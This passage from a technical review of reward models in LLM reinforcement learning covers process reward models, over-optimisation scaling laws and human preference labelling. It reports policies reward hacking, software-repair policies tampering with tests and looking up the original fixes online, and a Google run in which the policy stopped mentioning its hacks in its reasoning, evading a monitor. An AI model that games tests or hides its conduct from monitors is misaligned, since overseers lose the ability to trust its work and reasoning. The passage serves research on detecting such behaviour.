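| One PRM score per response, all groups | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per response, all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
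| Summed step scores, all groups | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, all-wrong groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups raised accuracy by 16.7 points when the PRM gave one score per response and by 6.1 points when it scored each step. With that restriction, scoring each step instead of the whole response added only 1.1 points. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use a PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate. On the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative improvements, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one small competition counts as a gain of 84%.

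They also checked for reward hacking by scoring the trained policies with a PRM not used in training. On the hardest problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared VeriGate with a policy trained on one PRM score per response. The PRM used in training scored that policy's responses higher than VeriGate's (0.51 to 0.20), while the outside PRM scored them lower (0.03 to 0.14). But the two policies had similarly low accuracy, reaching the right answer in 1.7% and 1.6% of attempts.

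## Why process reward models are hard to run in large training jobs

The policies trained on PRM scores in the last two sections had at most 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek tried a PRM while developing R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and dropped it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is not obvious what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may not be good enough and labels from people do not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole system.

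The team's PRM was good at choosing among finished responses and guiding a search, but in reinforcement learning the benefit was small for the extra computation. The account gives no accuracy figures and does not describe the PRM or its labels, so readers cannot tell whether a better PRM would have changed the decision.

### Steps that are hard to mark out and to judge

In a school mathematics solution, each line usually holds one calculation. R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained only on rule-based rewards, could write up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later 65,536. It also learned to recheck its work. In one example printed in DeepSeek's paper, the model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges the result, then writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the beginning. The abandoned algebra could count as one step, several steps, or part of a longer step that ends with the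 correction.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in step 4, then notices and corrects it in step 9. If the labelling convention marks everything after the first mistake as wrong, the correction scores zero and training discourages self-correction. If the process reward model judges each step separately, the correction scores well, but the policy can earn reward by making mistakes and fixing them. Monte Carlo labelling would probably give step 4 a high score, because the policy usually recovers from the mistake.

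Outside mathematics, a step can be useful without being true or false, such as deciding to look at a patient's medication before the test results. When DeepSeek tried tree search, which explores many partial answers, it had similar trouble training the model needed to estimate how promising each one is.

Human labellers could settle some of these cases, but large training jobs produce too many responses for them to label. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates on 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total. Labelling 1% of them would mean reading about 53,000 solutions. PRM800K, the largest human labelling effort described earlier, covered 75,000 much shorter solutions.

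### How a fixed PRM loses accuracy

A PRM can become less accurate during training even if its weights don't change. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses share a quirk, such as restating the question many times, and the PRM wrongly gives them a score of 1. It correctly gives all other responses a score of 0.5. A developer who tests the PRM on these responses will find it 99% accurate.

The standard objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drift, has a known solution:

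$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^{(1-0.5)/0.1}=148$. Its share of responses rises from 1% to 60%, and the PRM is now right only 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the quirk appears in 99.6% of responses.

In this example the PRM's errors stay the same and the policy moves towards them. New errors also appear, because the policy starts to write text unlike the PRM's training data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token sequences. Any labelled dataset covers a tiny part of that space, close to what the original policy wrote. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* says that on text outside that part, the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. The survey adds that even a small rewording produces a sequence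 the model has probably never seen, which may be why superficial changes can move its scores so much.

A strong drift penalty would slow this down, but large reasoning runs get much of their benefit from letting the policy change. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. Letting the policy change this much is fairly safe with verifiable rewards, but a developer who adds a PRM has to restrict the policy more or keep retraining the PRM.

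DeepSeek used learned rewards for qualities that no rule could check, such as helpfulness, but only briefly. The preference rewards were active only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage, because the team found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Brief use works for a finishing stage but would not work for a PRM meant to guide the policy through thousands of updates as it learns to reason.

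Retraining brings the PRM back in line with the policy's current outputs, but each time the developer has to sample new responses, label their steps, train the PRM and test it. Monte Carlo labelling takes a lot of compute for long responses. With eight completions per step, labelling a 100-step solution means generating about as much text as 396 solutions of the same length. PRIME avoids step labels but still has to update its reward model throughout training.

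How often a PRM needs retraining depends on how quickly the policy starts exploiting its flaws. In PURE's process-only run, accuracy collapsed soon after step 270. If R1-Zero had needed a new PRM every 250 updates, the team would have had to produce about 40. This estimate is rough because the two projects' updates differed in size.

### What a PRM adds to the training system

| Addition | What it involves | Where the cost comes from |
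|---|---|---|
| Another model in memory | Chips that hold the PRM while the policy trains | The weights alone take 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, and 140 GB for 70 billion |
| Scoring calls | The PRM reads every response before the policy can learn from it | Long responses, and even more for a judge that writes out its reasoning |
| Segmentation | Code that divides responses into steps and matches each score to the policy's tokens | Bad divisions give misleading scores, and the two models may split text into tokens differently |
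| Synchronisation | A record of which version of the PRM scored each response | Scores from different versions are not comparable |

The last row matters because large systems do not generate all their responses at once. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model released in June 2026, the policy keeps training while other chips generate new responses, and the system accepts responses from versions of the policy up to 40 updates old. If the developer switches to a new PRM partway through a group of responses, and it scores everything 0.1 higher than the old one, the advantages of the responses it scores will be inflated relative to the others in the group, whatever their quality. The developer has to rescore the whole group or let the old PRM finish it.

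Scoring a finished response takes less time than writing it, because a PRM can process all the tokens together, while the policy has to produce them one by one. But large jobs produce many tokens to score. Microsoft AI's updates use up to 12,000 responses, and late in training a response can run to 128,000 tokens. PRPO's training steps took 73% longer with a PRM, even on short mathematics solutions and with eight chips reserved for the PRM.

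### What published 2026 recipes use

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models and later combined them. One was for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for agent tasks such as repairing software, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft AI trained all three using a modified GRPO with one reward per response.

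For science and mathematics, a program or a model judge compares the final answer with a known one. A third of the problems were originally proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Microsoft AI had a model rewrite these as questions with checkable answers rather than score their reasoning, and dropped those it could not convert reliably. In agent tasks, where the policy may take many actions, graders assess the complete run and the system spreads the credit evenly over every token the policy wrote.

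The reward still includes some information about the process. On tool-use tasks, graders reward valid calls and discourage repeated ones. In artificial environments, a model judge divides each task into parts and grades them separately. But the results are combined into one reward for the whole run, so the system doesn't try to credit the particular action that earned it.

The specialists needed protection from reward hacking even without a PRM. Software-repair policies searched the internet and the project's version history for the original fix, and tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted network access and deleted the later history, which blocks those two routes no matter how the policy changes. Tampering was harder to stop, and the team still uses models to watch for it. Retraining a PRM isn't a permanent fix like these, because the new version has new errors.

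The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME without a separate PRM, so strong mathematical reasoning does not require one. The description of the rewards includes no comparison with a PRM or reason for leaving one out, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift towards training many specialists and merging them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own responses, and the specialist in the relevant subject scores them token by token. The method first appeared in Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to more than ten teachers. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Kimi K2.5 do not report using it.

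None of the recipes in the review lists a PRM, but this kind of distillation gives feedback that is even finer than step scores. The student learns as if each token $y_t$ had the reward

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.39. The implicit process rewards described earlier are also log ratios of two models' probabilities, with the model trained on outcomes in place of the teacher and the reference model in place of the student.

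Some laboratories are therefore willing to run extra models and score every token when they trust the signal. This suggests that the quality of a PRM's scores explains its absence better than the resources needed to run one. A teacher model needs no step labels or segmentation, and it has usually learned from verifiable rewards itself. But the student mostly learns what the teacher can already do, so developers still have to train the teacher by other means.

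Drift affects teacher models too. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert reads out NVIDIA's finding that distillation worked poorly when teachers and student came from very different training pipelines. NVIDIA hypothesizes that the student's responses were too unlike anything the teachers had learned from, which made the teachers' feedback less reliable. Its final recipe had two rounds, with refreshed teachers in the second.

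These documents are better evidence of what companies do than of what works. Lambert warns in the same conversation that recipes may look more different on paper than they are in practice, because each company chooses what to present. Timbers suspects that some changes follow fashion rather than careful testing. The review describes recipes stage by stage, so it could easily miss a PRM that a team used inside one stage or to filter data beforehand.

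### The risk of scoring private reasoning

Reasoning models usually write out their reasoning before the answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Rewarding that text may change what the policy writes there, which would make it less useful for detecting cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the policy's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not used for any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned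 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The policy still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer telltale words, so a monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while hacking got worse. In a comparable run where the reward could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence is one comparison between two small runs.

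This run penalized the policy for what its reasoning admitted. A PRM normally rewards correct steps instead, so the result does not directly show that a PRM would make a policy hide anything. An honest but mistaken step loses reward under a PRM because it is mistaken, and the policy can gain by reasoning better.

An indirect concern remains. Because a PRM scores only the written steps, a policy could learn to write a tidy derivation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. The risk is greater if the grading instructions also penalize signs of cheating, because an honest step such as "I'll just guess the pattern" then lowers the reward. Google's run does not show how large either effect would be. A developer could find out by repeating Google's comparison with a PRM, training one policy with its reasoning visible to the scorer and another with its reasoning hidden.

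A training job without a PRM can still reward the reasoning. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI reward their policies for keeping to one language while they reason. DeepSeek bases its helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but bases its safety reward on the entire response, including the reasoning. Penalizing harmful content in private reasoning is closer to Google's accident than rewarding correct algebra is.

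### Whether GRPO already does the job

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO can give different steps of a response different credit when responses in a group begin with the same words, even though it appears to credit every step equally.

Take four responses to one problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Suppose the first three responses open with the same sentence. Training pushes that sentence up once and down twice, for a total of −1. A Monte Carlo label gives the same result, because only one of the three continuations succeeded, and

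$$3\times\frac{\tfrac13-0.5}{0.5}=-1.$$

In general, if a set $\lambda$ of responses shares an opening, the total advantage of each token in that opening is

$$\sum_{i\in\lambda}A_i=|\lambda|\;\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{\lambda}(r)-\mathrm{mean}_{G}(r)}{\mathrm{std}_{G}(r)}$$

where $|\lambda|$ is the number of responses in the set and $G$ is the whole group. The shared tokens therefore get credit according to how often their continuations succeed, compared with the group average. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that the policy makes one update per batch.

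This hidden process reward covers only the parts of responses that overlap. Once a response differs from all the others, every remaining token gets the same credit. Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in 99.8% of groups of six when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a group counts if just two of its responses share a few opening words. They also found that shared openings covered more of each response as training went on. In long responses the overlap may still be small. If two responses have a 99% chance of agreeing on each next token, they share 99 tokens on average. That is about 1% of a 10,000-token response, so a mistake halfway through would get no separate score.

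Sullivan and Koller also argue that the factor $|\lambda|$ is a flaw, because it lets common openings dominate the update. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it. It improved average accuracy on five benchmarks in three of four comparisons, with the largest gain from 48.4% under ordinary GRPO to 55.8%. The model in that comparison scored 51.8% before training, so part of the gain comes from avoiding the damage done by ordinary GRPO. The factor also has a purpose, since it weights each opening by how often the policy uses it. Removing it favours rare openings, which may help exploration.

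Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) question whether step feedback is needed even in principle. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes instead of step rewards grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the data cover the individual steps a good policy would take. This addresses a common worry about outcome rewards, that long solutions can combine steps in exponentially many ways and no dataset can cover them all. They argue that if outcome training does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the data.

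The theorem still allows a large gap in practice, because a polynomial factor can be big when a task has hundreds of steps. The coverage condition matters more, because a policy that has never taken the right action has no data on it, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. The same paper also proves that a policy's own advantage function can serve as a process reward if there is a way to check answers or complete partial solutions. This function measures how much each step changes the chance of success, so a developer could estimate it from Monte Carlo labels before and after the step.

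*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared PRMs and ORMs on choosing among finished responses in 14 subject areas. Among models that output a score directly, the two types performed about equally well. Among models that write a critique first, the ORM was the most reliable across subjects and the PRM was not competitive. The paper attributes this to noise in automatic step labels and to long responses in which the policy corrects itself. Errors also accumulate as responses get longer. If a PRM judges each sound step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time, but only 13% of the time for a 100-step solution. These results concern selection rather than training, so they do not show that a PRM would be a poor reward, but they make it hard to assume that gains in mathematics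 will carry over to other subjects.

### Long agent tasks with rare success

The case for PRMs is strongest when outcome rewards provide almost no signal. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, all the attempts in a group of 128 will fail 88% of the time. GRPO then learns nothing from the group, and the hidden process reward disappears too, because every opening has the same success rate of zero. Microsoft AI's system avoids such tasks. It first samples 16 responses and continues only if between 5% and 80% earn a positive reward. It then samples up to 128 and keeps the problem only if the rate is between 10% and 80%. This saves computation, but the policy learns nothing directly from the hardest tasks.

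Step scores could make those attempts useful. If an agent completes each stage of a 20-stage task 80% of the time, it finishes the whole task in 1.2% of attempts. A change in behaviour that raises one stage to 90% raises overall success only to 1.3%. Detecting that improvement from final results, with a difference of two standard errors, would take about 47,000 attempts with each behaviour. Detecting it from scores for that one stage would take about 100. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie does not rule out this advantage, because it treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. Here, one failed stage fails the whole task, and the final result does not show which stage it was.

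Some of DeepSeek's objections also apply less to agent tasks. Each action and its result form a natural step, so segmentation is easy. A scorer can often check a step against something outside the policy's text, such as a file, a database or a program's output. Qiu and colleagues' PRM does this for data analysis. Running software and waiting for tools already takes time, so the PRM may take up a smaller share of the total running time than it does in mathematics.

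Much of this argument supports step feedback in general rather than a learned PRM. If a program can check that an agent has reproduced a bug or put a database in the right state, a rule can reward that stage, and no PRM has to be retrained. A developer can also start with easier versions of the task, or have the policy imitate a few successful runs until it succeeds often enough for outcome rewards to work. A PRM is most useful in the remaining stages, where success is rare and progress is recognisable but no rule can define it, though its mistakes are also hardest to catch there. VeriGate used a PRM only in groups where every attempt was wrong, and the gain was small, but its tasks were mathematics problems rather than long agent runs.

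## What more labels, larger reward models and more training buy

A developer with a bigger budget can spend it on more prompts, responses or labels, which researchers often group together as "data". A prompt is a task for the policy, a response is one sampled attempt at it, and a label is a judgement about one or more responses. For InstructGPT, one prompt could yield up to 36 comparison labels, while the prompts used to train the policy needed no human labels.

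With a learned reward, the reward model's accuracy is usually the first limit on improvement. That accuracy depends on the number of labels and the variety of the labelled prompts. If it is too low, extra responses and longer training mostly help the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes. Verifiable rewards largely remove this limit, and improvement then depends on the supply of suitable problems and how much the model can learn from them.

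### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its performance gets worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, and tracked the gold score.

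If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly optimisation backfires later. Setting the slope to zero gives the location of each peak:

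$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which best-of-$n$ peaks and the reward at that peak. The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the reward there from 1.4 to 1.8.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clear trend. This is probably because more labels cover more of the unfamiliar responses that a policy produces as it drifts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons that the longer answer won, which keeps scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. A larger set of comparisons is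 more likely to include long answers that lost, so the policy can drift further before the reward model starts to favour worse answers.

Training the reward model for four passes over the same labelled comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

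These experiments used models that are now outdated and labels free of human error, but the shape of the curve has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

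### What the next gain costs in labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the number of labels. The largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

$$\Delta\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

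If each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ responses beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so if a fraction $p$ of them are relevant, the labels are enough to choose among about $2pM$ relevant responses. A KL divergence of $K$ is enough to choose among about $e^K$. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain, so $K$ should grow with $\log M$. With ten times as many labels, the allowed divergence can rise by about 2.3.

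The theory assumes that a label gives no information about any other response, but developers train reward models to judge responses that nobody has labelled, so the experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gold reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when added noise flipped a third of the labels.

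On this curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 labels would take about 1.2 billion labels. A curve in plain $\log M$ fits the smallest proxy almost equally well and gives 150 million. Both numbers are far outside the range of the data, but on either curve each further gain of that size takes many times more labels than the last.

Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts would probably help less.

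### Prompts, responses and model size

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied prompts and responses separately. They trained more than 20 models in three sizes, with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from preference labels for general chat and correctness labels for mathematics and code.

One test used 11,000 mathematics questions. Some reward models trained on all the questions, with 5 to 40 solutions each, and others trained on a fraction of the questions, with 40 solutions each. Labeling 5 solutions to each of the 11,000 questions takes 55,000 correctness labels, and so does labeling 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions. With the same number of labels, the reward models trained on more questions were better at choosing among solutions to new problems.

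In policy training, the team sampled between 1 and 16 responses per prompt. Sampling four gave most of the improvement, and the team recommends four or eight. The table gives a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks after reinforcement learning, which raised it from 50.7.

| Training method | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
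| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with PPO and four responses. Quadrupling the responses to 16 added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, 16 responses made the policy clearly worse, and the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

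Training the policy on more prompts did little to improve benchmark scores. The team collected over 200,000 prompts, but scores rose quickly and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter policy. The same decline appeared with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so policies being larger than their reward model can't be the whole explanation. Larger policies also start with fewer mistakes to correct.

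The team also tested process supervision, using Monte Carlo step labels for mathematics and outcome labels for everything else. These PRMs beat ORMs at every size tested when choosing among 64 solutions to MATH-500 problems. On tasks without step labels, the 9-billion-parameter PRM beat its ORM on programming problems and lost on graduate-level science questions, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse. The team therefore used only ORMs to train policies, which leaves open how training policies with a PRM scales.

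### Larger process reward models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The PRMs' accuracy at choosing solutions to mathematics problems rose quickly with size at first, then more and more slowly. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the error of its reward model, POLAR, on held-out data fell along a power law as the model grew, provided there was enough data. But reducing this error need not improve a policy by the same amount.

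The choice of labels also affected the PRMs. Chen and colleagues compared three datasets, using 400,000 examples from each. The best PRM was trained on a mixture of PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd*, filtered to keep steps where several language models agreed about the error. The test does not show whether the mixing or the filtering helped more.

They also found that a PRM trained on mathematics worked well on code. Choosing among eight programs from a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 86.0% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, while a PRM trained on code reached 84.2%. This may still be compatible with Hou and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared their PRM with the code PRM, which had learned from a language model's labels, and with a majority vote, which scored 81.5% when a single sample scored 81.1%. Hou and colleagues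 compared theirs with an ORM trained on correctness labels for code, and a mathematics PRM could easily lose to that ORM even if it beat Chen and colleagues' baselines.

### When more prompts make the policy worse

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tried a far larger increase in prompts, adding five million new ones to an original million. A policy with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their test set with or without the additions.

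Their system used verifiable rewards where possible. Elsewhere, a generative reward model (a language model trained to compare two responses) judged the policy's response against a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses generated before reinforcement learning began, as chosen by a Bradley-Terry reward model.

The policy's responses scored higher than the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. When the team read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. The team therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and moved mathematics and coding tasks to the start of training. Together these changes raised the test score from 37.7 to 38.8. For a policy with about 150 billion parameters on a harder test set,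 they raised it from 34.0 to 35.4, and selecting prompts alone raised it to 35.1.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% lowered performance. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. However, they added prompts in order of score, so each larger share included more prompts where the policy was already more likely to be exploiting the reward model's errors. The result shows that adding such prompts lowers performance, but it doesn't show that adding more prompts as good as the first 10% would.

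Test scores also kept improving for different lengths of time under the three types of reward. They improved throughout training on tasks with verifiable rewards, and until about step 2,800 on tasks where the generative reward model had a known answer. When that model had no known answer, scores improved only until about step 2,100, and the Bradley-Terry model did no better. The known answer therefore seems to have protected against reward hacking more than the generative format did. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since mathematics usually has a known answer and creative writing does not.

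### How verifiable rewards change the picture

More recent studies overturn two of Hou and colleagues' findings when rewards are verifiable. In that setting, training keeps improving the model for much longer, and sampling far more than eight responses per prompt can be worthwhile. The studies do not show that either is true of learned rewards, where results from Shen and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues support the earlier findings.

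Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the effect of longer training. They describe the pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $B=2$, close to the value for the team's own recipe, a run reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve accurately predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. The whole run reused a set of about 53,000 problems.

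The performance ceiling depends on more than the data. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Allowing longer responses also raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so what looks like a limit of the data can be a numerical problem in the training code.

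In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of responses between problems, responses per problem and updates. With a small budget, sampling few responses per problem and making more updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of responses per problem rose and then levelled off at 512 for a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems and at a lower number for hard ones. One reason larger numbers helped is that training on some problems can undo progress on others. With eight responses per problem, the policy ended up failing some problems it had originally solved at least 30% of the time, while sampling more responses per problem spread progress more evenly.

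Extra responses could not make up for a shortage of prompts. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set to 500 problems, the best number of responses fell to 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

Large groups can also restart progress in a stalled run. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 responses per prompt. It improved again when they trained it with 512 responses per prompt, while further training with 16 made it worse. Their explanation is that an update can lower the probability of correct answers that the policy did not sample. If the policy finds a certain solution 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses misses it 85% of the time, and a group of 512 only 0.6%.

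Not every study finds that sampling more responses per prompt helps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 responses per prompt on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Both settings reached similar peak performance. Using 5 responses took less compute early in training, although the model learned more from each prompt with 64. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 responses per prompt when they kept the total number of responses per update the same. Sampling a very large number of responses per prompt may therefore help only late in long runs, or on problems harder than GSM8K's.

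Policy size also seems to have a different effect when rewards are verifiable. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same data, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. This conflicts less with Hou and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Tan and colleagues measured the proportional fall in errors. A larger policy can remove a larger share of its errors and still gain fewer points, because it starts with fewer errors. If training removes a quarter of the errors, a model that fails 60% of problems gains 15 points and one that fails 20% gains 5.

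The same study tested how many times training can reuse the same problems. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times caused overfitting. A developer could therefore replace 50,000 different problems with 2,000, as long as the smaller set covers the same range of difficulty. The gains barely carried over to code and science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Improving those skills requires problems from the same subjects, and preference labels where no rule can check the answers.

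## Preference labels from people

When no rule can check an answer, developers can ask people which of two responses is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how NVIDIA does this. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions helped produce the dataset's 40,476 labelled pairs.

### From a prompt to a label

NVIDIA's researchers collected preference labels for prompts that people had typed into chatbots. They took the prompts from two public collections of conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. They filtered out potentially unsafe material and sent the pairs of answers to two contractors. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied them for prompts in 13 languages other than English.

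Annotators first screen out prompts that the instructions rule out, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice. They then rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and write 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness rating. Finally, they compare the two responses and mark one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or mark neither as valid. They may use a search engine but not a language model.

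The instructions also say which qualities matter most. If the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England but gets the date and city right. Length should matter only when responses are tied on every more important quality.

Three to five people judge each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The team keeps the three scores closest together, 1, 2 and 3, and averages them to get 2. The dataset then records that the second response is better and omits the two scores that favored the first. The team drops the pair if the closest three scores span more than two points or if anyone marks both responses as invalid.

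Contractors also check the annotators' work. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Scale AI, the contractor, removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. In total, Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

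### What a label costs in time

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed professional annotators as they compared responses in short conversations, then had them watch a replay and explain their reasoning aloud. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed a harder task that involved a difficult question, a source document and two long responses.

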